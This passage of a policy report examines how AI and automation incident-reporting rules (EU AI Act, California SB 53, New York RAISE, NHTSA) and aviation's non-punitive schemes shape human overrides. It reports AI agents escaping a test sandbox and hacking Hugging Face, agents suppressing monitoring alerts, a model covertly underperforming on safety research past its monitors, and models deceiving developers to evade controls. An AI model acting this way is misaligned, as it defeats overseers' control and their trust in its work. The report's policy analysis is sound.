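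When workers' reliance on the AI was visible rather than private, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be in the same task, but they still seemed to worry about looking dependent on the AI. When they could choose which trait their public feedback would emphasise, those whose AI use would also appear in it were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement.

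Their worry had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and paid each according to their partner's future accuracy. The workers penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

The evaluator saw each worker's overall rate of reliance, and no single wrong answer did much harm. This may explain why the workers' behavior seems to contradict the idea that agreement is safer. After a missed brain bleed, jurors look at one terrible outcome and see that the software had given the right answer. People may want to look independent when someone reviews their average and obedient when someone investigates a disaster. A reporting mandate can create both situations, since investors may read an operator's annual total while a court examines a single event.

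Almog's experiment gives the clearest evidence on the effect of recording itself, because the groups differed only in what the evaluator would see. The tennis study also measured exposure, but a public reversal could also lead to an awkward ruling, and the study can't separate the two effects. In the election study, the effect of scrutiny is hard to separate from a judge's wish to stay in office. The Kentucky studies measured the effect of a new law and its recommendations, not the effect of recording a judge's disagreement.

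### Reasons in writing

Requiring people to explain why they depart from an algorithm could still improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made override decisions no better than random. If having to give a reason discouraged overrides like these, the requirement would do little harm.

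Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia judges varied widely in their use of risk scores in sentencing, even though others had held up the state's system as a national model. A defendant's sentence may therefore depend on which judge hears the case. Written reasons would at least let a higher court or a researcher see what each judge relied on.

But a duty to explain may deter sound overrides more than weak ones. A judge with a weak reason can simply write "flight risk", while a test driver may struggle to put a well-founded hunch into words. None of these studies compared people who had to justify an override with similar people who didn't, so they can't show which overrides the duty would prevent. Lee and colleagues cite research by Lerner and Tetlock showing that accountability can reduce or amplify bias, depending on the conditions under which people expect to justify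 themselves.

A record of decisions can be useful even if nobody writes down the reasons for them. The Kentucky court data that Albright used covered defendants' risk factors and bail decisions, whether or not the judge had followed the recommendation. That was enough to estimate how much the recommendation changed judges' decisions, even though the data did not show what judges and court officers had discussed.

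## What AI rules require to be reported

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires operators to report when an overseer overrides a system. Most require a report only after someone has been hurt or something has been damaged, so operators usually have nothing to report if an overseer steps in early. The main exceptions are a European duty to warn the authorities about a risky system, which does not apply yet, and California's vehicle-testing rules, which cover takeovers in response to a malfunction.

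Most of these laws are new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since enacted their own.

A hypothetical case helps to compare these rules. A hospital uses an AI agent to remove duplicate files from its patient records. The agent misreads an instruction and prepares to delete the records themselves, but an employee who is watching stops it before it causes any harm.

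### The power to stop a system in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in robotic surgery. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the *provider* and the organisation that uses it is the *deployer*. In the hospital case, the deployer is the operator.

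The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that an overseer can disregard, override or reverse the output, or safely halt the system with a "stop" button. It does not require anyone to count or report these interventions.

The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closer to making an intervention reportable. If a deployer has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the deployer must suspend the system and inform both the provider or distributor and the national authority "without undue delay", whether or not anyone has been harmed.

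This duty applies when the deployer has reason to believe the system may pose a risk, whether or not an overseer has intervened. A nurse who overrides one doubtful alert does not trigger it if the hospital still has good grounds to think the software is safe. But interventions can be evidence of a risk. If staff have stopped the software twenty times for the same fault, the hospital would struggle to argue that it had no reason for concern.

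Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents*. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

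The words "leads to" in the AI Act exclude most near misses. European law on medical devices, whose wording lawmakers could have reused, also covers malfunctions that "might have led" to death or a serious decline in health.

The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives a provider at most 15 days to report an incident after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can file an incomplete report first.

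The Commission had to issue guidance on these rules by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September but does not appear to have published the final version. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73. Hospitals can learn of a risk from a report of harm at another hospital, but they would learn of it sooner if reports also covered harm that overseers averted.

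### Which European duties apply now

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

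The postponement does not affect Article 73, which is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Providers of high-risk systems are therefore formally required to report serious incidents already, but it is unclear who these providers are because the EU also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that failed to report an incident this month could use both points in its defence.

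A final version of the guidance could clarify this, along with smaller questions that matter to the hospital, such as whether losing records counts as serious harm to property if staff later restore them from a backup.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The draft guidance on Article 73 (European Commission, 2025) does not cover this duty.

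A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the rules. Developers that sign it promise an initial report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the code, a near miss can also require a developer to update its safety report on a model, if it undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer sends that update to the AI Office, so the regulator can learn about near misses this way.

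According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason not to report, although investigators may still find a violation from the facts in a report.

The code's rules on management may affect overseers more than its deadlines do. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must define who is responsible for managing risk, give those people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. An engineer deciding whether to halt a model will probably care more about that culture than about a 15-day deadline, but the culture is much harder for a regulator to check.

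The EU AI Act may not cover interventions during a developer's own tests, because it excludes research and testing before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the European authorities. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require one in future cases.

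### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as those trained with a huge amount of computing. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

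Most kinds of critical safety incident under the law require actual harm. Stealing or tampering with a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or losing control of the model, counts if it causes death or injury. So does harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. The company must therefore still file a report when an overseer catches such a model early, and the overseer's discovery may be what triggers the duty to report.

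The threshold for reporting is high. California officials concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet it, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

SB 53 exempts individual reports from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, which would make it difficult for newspapers to rank AI companies the way reporters once ranked self-driving cars. The law also bans retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but it doesn't specifically protect an engineer whose manager thinks they stop the model too often.

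New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required reports of some events that hurt nobody, such as a critical failure of a model's safeguards, if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor largely replaced this with California's definition. The original wording might have required a report when an overseer halted a model after its safeguards failed, but the amended wording generally won't. New York kept its reporting deadline of 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

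### Federal rules in the United States

The federal government has no comparable incident law for AI developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 a White House task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. If "other incidents" comes to include averted break-ins, developers could start reporting overseers' interventions even though no statute requires it.

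Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that, for now, companies decide how, when and what to report when an AI system breaks out of its limits. This reasonably describes averted incidents in the United States, but it overstates companies' discretion in Europe.

Federal law could still override the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't override a state statute without an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 seems to have survived so far, since California officials were applying its threshold to the Hugging Face case in September 2026.

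The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Its standing order covers self-driving systems and driver-assistance systems that can steer and control speed together. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones. They report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly.

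The order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a driver who takes over two seconds before impact doesn't change whether the company has to report it. A takeover that prevents the crash isn't reported.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What is published | Protection for the person reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Reason to think the system presents a risk; serious incidents | Without undue delay; immediately for serious incidents | Provider and national authority, among others | No routine publication | EU whistleblower law | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
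| EU Article 73 | Serious harm or breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | No routine publication | EU whistleblower law | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Article 55 and code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office | No routine publication | EU whistleblower law; code bans retaliation | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
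| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised annual summary | Ban on retaliation against safety staff | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual summary | None of its own | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
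| Federal crash order | Crash soon after automation was in use | 5 days, or monthly | NHTSA | Individual crash records, with some details withheld | Separate federal whistleblower law | Daily fines that can exceed $100 million in total |

The €15 million figure for Article 73 follows Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

### The hospital case under each rule

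Suppose the company that built the hospital's agent also developed the model behind it and is large enough to fall under every law on general-purpose or frontier models.

The hospital and the developer would first have to determine whether the agent is high-risk, because Articles 26 and 73 cover only high-risk systems. Tidying up files does not clearly fit any of the listed high-risk uses, so the articles may not apply. The agent would be high-risk if it also decided which emergency patients to treat first.

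Even if the agent is high-risk, Article 73 requires no report after the halt, because none of the harms it lists occurred. If the employee had waited and the agent had deleted the records, the developer might have had to report it, for example if a doctor had then given a patient a dangerous drug because the allergy record was gone.

Once Article 26 applies, it could require a report after the halt. The hospital would have to consider whether the agent may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. If an employee had given the agent a command that the manual warned against, the hospital could reasonably decide that the agent poses no such risk. If the agent had misread a proper command, the hospital would probably have to suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities.

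Waiting would not remove this duty either, since the hospital had the same reason for concern before the deletion as after it. In practice, though, a halt is logged and probably leads to an awkward meeting, while an employee who feels uneasy and does nothing leaves no record unless the deletion goes ahead.

The halt would not count as a serious incident under Article 55 or the code of practice. The developer might have to update its safety report if the near miss showed that the model was more dangerous than the developer had believed. But it might never hear about the halt, because Article 55 does not require the hospital to report it to the developer.

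SB 53 would not require a report after the halt unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Even deleting every record would not by itself require a report if nobody was injured and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. If a patient was injured, the developer would have to decide whether the deletion counted as a loss of control over the model. New York's law would have much the same requirements from January.

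The federal crash order doesn't apply to hospitals. In the equivalent case on the road, the company reports nothing if the driver brakes before the car reaches a pedestrian, but has five days to report the crash if the driver waits and the car hits the pedestrian.

Other laws might matter more to the hospital. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report the accidental destruction of personal data, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the software were a medical device, the near miss itself could also be reportable because it "might have led" to serious harm, but a program that only stores and sorts files would usually not qualify.

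### Where the pressure on caution comes from

Rules triggered by harm should make overseers slightly quicker to step in, because they add to *q*, the penalty for waiting when harm follows. If a mandatory report and the inquiry after it added 20 to *q* in the earlier example, and the overseer felt that increase, the threshold for stepping in would fall from 5/100 (5%) to 5/120 (about 4.2%). These rules don't discourage anyone from acting, but an overseer who already steps in too often could become a little more defensive.

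Article 26 could instead discourage halts. As an invented example, suppose one in 20 halts leads the hospital to conclude that it must suspend the whole system, at a cost of 100. The average halt then costs an extra 5, which doubles the threshold for halting to 10%. A hospital that finds a dangerous fault should want to suspend the system anyway, but managers who depend on the agent might prefer not to know about a fault, or might record the halt as a user's mistake.

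The strength of this pressure depends largely on the guidelines that the Act tells the Commission to issue on applying Article 26. If the guidelines treated every halt as a sign that the system may present a risk, hospitals would have good reason to discourage halts. The pressure would be much weaker if a single precautionary halt, without other evidence of a fault, did not count as such a sign. SB 53 raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a developer has to report some deceptive models only if somebody notices the deception.

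When rules require reports only after harm occurs, regulators learn little from the disasters that overseers prevent. According to GovAI, the public knows about recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, affected businesses and government evaluators. GovAI also notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. A company that doesn't disclose its near misses may look safer than one that does.

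The suppression that critics fear is therefore more likely to come from how operators, investors and the public use records of interventions than from the legal triggers in these AI laws. Some of these records are not required by any law, such as those behind Uber's target in Arizona. Article 26 will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, and those logs may well show each halt. The hospital will also have to give its overseers "the necessary support", but the article does not expressly forbid managers from ranking them by how often they halt the agent.

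## What followed when AI developers disclosed or withheld incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. By early December, California had sued OpenAI over the break-in, a federal agency had subpoenaed the company, and European officials were reportedly preparing a formal investigation. Another developer with an embarrassing incident might conclude that it is safer not to disclose it.

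Incident disclosures often describe events that overseers failed to stop, whereas intervention counts record the times they acted. OpenAI's employees did not know about the break-in for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), so there was no intervention for anyone to punish. A lawsuit over such an event, like a rule triggered by harm, should make overseers quicker to stop an agent, but it could also lead companies to tell the public less about what their overseers missed.

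### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI says it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It could have tried to stay silent publicly, but the victim already knew. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

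On 26 August OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and revealed little new.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own findings the same day. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI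 had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR also wrote that it wanted to "reduce or counteract disincentives for voluntarily sharing important information". It knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in, and said this had affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. Concern that developers would share less had therefore influenced the public account of the incident, at least slightly, months before California sued.

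In September OpenAI promised to disclose more. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models over the previous six months. It was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

Two weeks later, the public learned of employee warnings that OpenAI had not volunteered. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives they were worried about poor monitoring of models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

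### What the authorities objected to

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry in the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The inquiry therefore seems to reach beyond the companies that had announced break-ins.

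State officials mostly wanted more information. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI after the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 14 October, eight states sued the company. Many of their claims resembled ones that Meta had recently settled, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, compares California's later suit with those from the eight states, Florida and Texas. In most of the other states' suits that mention the agents, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of hiding the incidents from ChatGPT's users. The remedies states have requested include a duty to disclose incidents.

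The EU's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked both companies about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that relays news reports. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

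California's case is the most detailed. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack on Hugging Face. In a complaint filed on 16 November, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how well it controlled those tests, and obstructed his investigation. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The obstruction allegation concerns a refusal to disclose, and none of the three allegations treats announcing an incident as an offence.

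Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court found 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities Bonta named, the penalties would total only $400,000. Losing profits or redesigning its tests could cost the company far more.

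OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and promised to keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Disclosures as evidence

OpenAI's disclosures helped Bonta build his case. Boone recounts that Bonta cited OpenAI's announcement in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report from a month later in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI's earlier warnings also make it easier to accuse the company of ignoring a known danger. Bonta notes that it had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports his argument that this one was "entirely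 foreseeable".

The research report may be OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November. In it, OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, and the company did not find its exact cause.

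Outsiders would have struggled to discover this. No regulator appears to have opened a case over the report, but if it is the one Bonta cited, a voluntary research finding became evidence in a lawsuit within 12 days. That would worry a company's lawyers more than the subpoenas over Hugging Face, because in that case an outside victim had already found the break-in.

OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That total could include both an escape that an overseer stopped within minutes and one that nobody noticed for days. If courts and newspapers treat the two kinds of escape alike, the figure becomes much like California's old count of takeovers. OpenAI would then have a reason to define "loss of control" narrowly, and its managers might be less grateful to an overseer who finds another case.

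### What concealment cost Cruise

The case of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, shows what can happen when a company leaves out the most serious part of an incident it discloses. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

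Cruise described the collision to journalists and in its first crash report to the federal government, but left out the dragging. The day after the collision, employees showed California's Department of Motor Vehicles a video without mentioning the dragging aloud. The department said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it later learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that employees had relied on the video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had interfered with playback. The firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

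On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It cited both the company's misrepresentation of safety information and the danger of the cars, so full disclosure might not have prevented the suspension. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned the following month.

The later penalties were all for what Cruise had told the authorities or failed to tell them. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The total, about $2.1 million, was small for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing permits and trust hurt Cruise much more. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business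 that December, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

### When silence is the cheaper choice

Cruise had little chance of keeping its secret, because its car had filmed the crash, the injured woman was a witness, and several agencies were asking questions. By contrast, many AI incidents have no victim and leave no record outside the company.

A company that cares only about its own losses will compare the cost of disclosing an incident with the cost of being caught hiding it, multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose disclosure costs 10 in lawsuits and bad press, and being caught costs 30. Hiding the incident is then cheaper if the chance of being caught is below one in three. If lawsuits that draw on voluntary reports raise the cost of disclosure to 20, that threshold rises to two in three.

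OpenAI could hardly have hidden an attack that Hugging Face had discovered, but it could probably have kept its findings about underperformance to itself. Penalties after disclosure therefore most discourage developers from reporting problems that nobody else can see, which are the reports outsiders need most. Employees who are willing to talk make it riskier for a developer to stay silent, as the account of the ignored warnings shows.

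There is no evidence yet that developers are disclosing less. OpenAI published its November report after the FTC's subpoenas and the eight states' lawsuits. But California's suit is only three weeks old, and a decline would be hard to detect because nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they have withheld. If OpenAI refused to describe all its known incidents, as Bonta claims, that could be an early sign of a decline or ordinary legal caution, since companies under investigation often hand over as little as they can. Vinyas argues that if OpenAI did obstruct the investigation, its public statements about transparency are hard to take as sincere.

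Other developers may notice which companies have attracted attention. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, yet the European requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that had announced break-ins. Their agents had attacked outside organisations, which would interest a regulator however it found out, so the requests may not have been a penalty for candour, though they look like one. California sued OpenAI but not Anthropic, which had also disclosed its incidents.

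Immunity for anything a company discloses would remove the fear of disclosing, but it would also let a company test dangerous models carelessly and avoid punishment by publishing a blog post. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. If he can prove that, and if executives did dismiss employees' warnings, the July announcement is a poor reason to excuse the company. A narrower protection would cover honest reports of errors, as aviation's reporting schemes do, but still allow punishment for recklessness and false statements. It would not have protected Cruise, but it would do the most good for findings like the one on underperformance, where OpenAI looked for a problem in its own model and published what it found.

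## Confidential and non-punitive reporting in aviation

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to pass the warning on to other airlines. Six weeks later, as NASA (2021) recounts, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

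Within months, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a national scheme of *non-punitive reporting*, which protects people who report honest errors or near misses from punishment. Often only the crew knows that a near miss happened. If pilots expect to be fined for reporting one, few will, and other crews won't be warned. Fear of punishment can also discourage pilots from breaking off a manoeuvre, because they may have to explain the mistake that made them do so.

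### How NASA handles a report

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, drone operators and anyone else can report an actual or potential safety problem. The reports go to NASA because, unlike the FAA, it can't fine pilots or suspend their licences. The FAA gave NASA this role in August 1975, expecting people to report more freely if the regulator never saw their names.

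The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA sends a warning without names to whoever can fix it. After one such warning, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then deletes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the date-stamped strip to the reporter, and destroys the original report. NASA adds selected accounts to a database that anyone can search.

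Suppose a pilot climbs above the assigned altitude by mistake and a controller notices. The FAA can't use the pilot's report as evidence, but it can act on what the controller saw and may still find that the pilot broke the rules. It will not impose a fine or suspension, however, if the mistake was inadvertent, the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years, and the pilot can use the returned strip to prove that the report was sent to NASA within ten days.

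The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. If someone reports a crime or an accident, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

This bargain gives pilots the strongest reason to report mistakes that somebody else may have noticed, because an error that nobody saw carries little risk of punishment anyway. That is one reason not to draw statistical conclusions from the number of reports, which SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023, but the increase doesn't show that flying became more dangerous or that pilots became more honest.

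### What happened when Denmark ended secrecy and restored it

Denmark provides better evidence that protection matters, because it weakened the protection before strengthening it. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to disclose the contents of its incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007).

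In 2001, the Danish parliament required pilots, controllers and certified mechanics to report incidents and made failure to report punishable by a fine. In return, those who reported within 72 hours gained immunity from prosecution and discipline. The law also exempted the reports from freedom of information requests and made leaking them an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, and that an employer can still retrain a controller or withdraw a certificate for safety reasons. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is immune only after reporting it too, so a controller who stays silent risks being punished for the mistake.

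Reports from flight crews rose by more than 75% in the first two years, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. If these reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of that level. Some of the gain may therefore have been a recovery from the drop after the earlier disclosure.

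Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) says that air traffic controllers' reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, roughly tripled in the new system's first year, from 15 to between 40 and 50. It also compares 980 total reports that year with 15 the year before, but this comparison is less fair. The paper gives the same 15 as the earlier number of losses of separation, and the new system also covered equipment failures and departures from procedure, so most of the 980 were probably kinds of event that the earlier figure left out.

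The law introduced immunity, secrecy and a fine for not reporting at the same time, and the controllers' employer added briefings and electronic forms. The rise in reports therefore can't show how much immunity achieved by itself. The drop after 1997 is better evidence about the effect of secrecy, because it followed the forced disclosure and came before all these changes.

More reports don't prove that flying became safer. Danish private pilots were involved in 23 reported *runway incursions* (unauthorised entries onto a runway) in 2002, 52 in 2003 and nine in 2006. The regulator had begun a campaign against them in autumn 2002, and the reports showed that most of the problem was at a single airport with a complicated layout. The figures for 2002 and 2003 alone would have suggested that the campaign was failing. The later fall is encouraging, especially because reports of all kinds still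 averaged about 3,700 a year, but private pilots may have become less willing to report.

### American controllers and unverified reports

In July 2008 the FAA began a non-punitive reporting scheme for its air traffic controllers. A committee with one member each from management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight office reviews every report. Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA can't discipline the controller who filed it. By the end of 2011 the scheme had collected more than 41,000 reports, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012).

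Recorded errors in which controllers let aircraft get too close rose from 1,234 in the 2009 fiscal year to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed the increase mostly to better reporting. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that this was only part of the explanation. At centres where computers had detected errors for years, the count rose by 39%, or 136 errors. Another 147 were landings in Southern California that the FAA reclassified as errors after it withdrew a local exemption. These two groups account for 43% of the increase, and neither depends on controllers reporting more openly.

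About half of the reports of specific events described something missing from the FAA's official records. The committees did not check those reports with local managers, because asking could reveal which controller had filed them. The inspector general argued that trends based on them were unreliable. The controllers' union, NATCA, replied in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* that much of the data might otherwise have remained unknown. Unverified reports can still point investigators to a dangerous runway, but they are a poor basis for judging whether errors are becoming more common.

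The committees were also very reluctant to find fault. They rejected only eight of more than 28,000 event reports under the gross negligence clause, and accepted reports about controllers who had fallen asleep or watched videos on duty. They assigned extra training in just 1.3% of cases. One controller, who had been certified for only eight days, let a small plane and a Boeing 737 come dangerously close to each other. The facility's managers asked for the controller to get more training, but the committee refused because the controller had no history of poor performance. Because many controllers regarded training as punishment, the scheme's protection from punishment also kept some of them from getting help.

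### How Dallas managers blamed pilots

There was a different problem at the radar facility that guides aircraft around Dallas/Fort Worth airport, where managers decided what counted as a controller's error. From about 1996, supervisors who suspected an error asked the controller about it, and replayed the radar recording only if the controller admitted that the aircraft might have come too close together.

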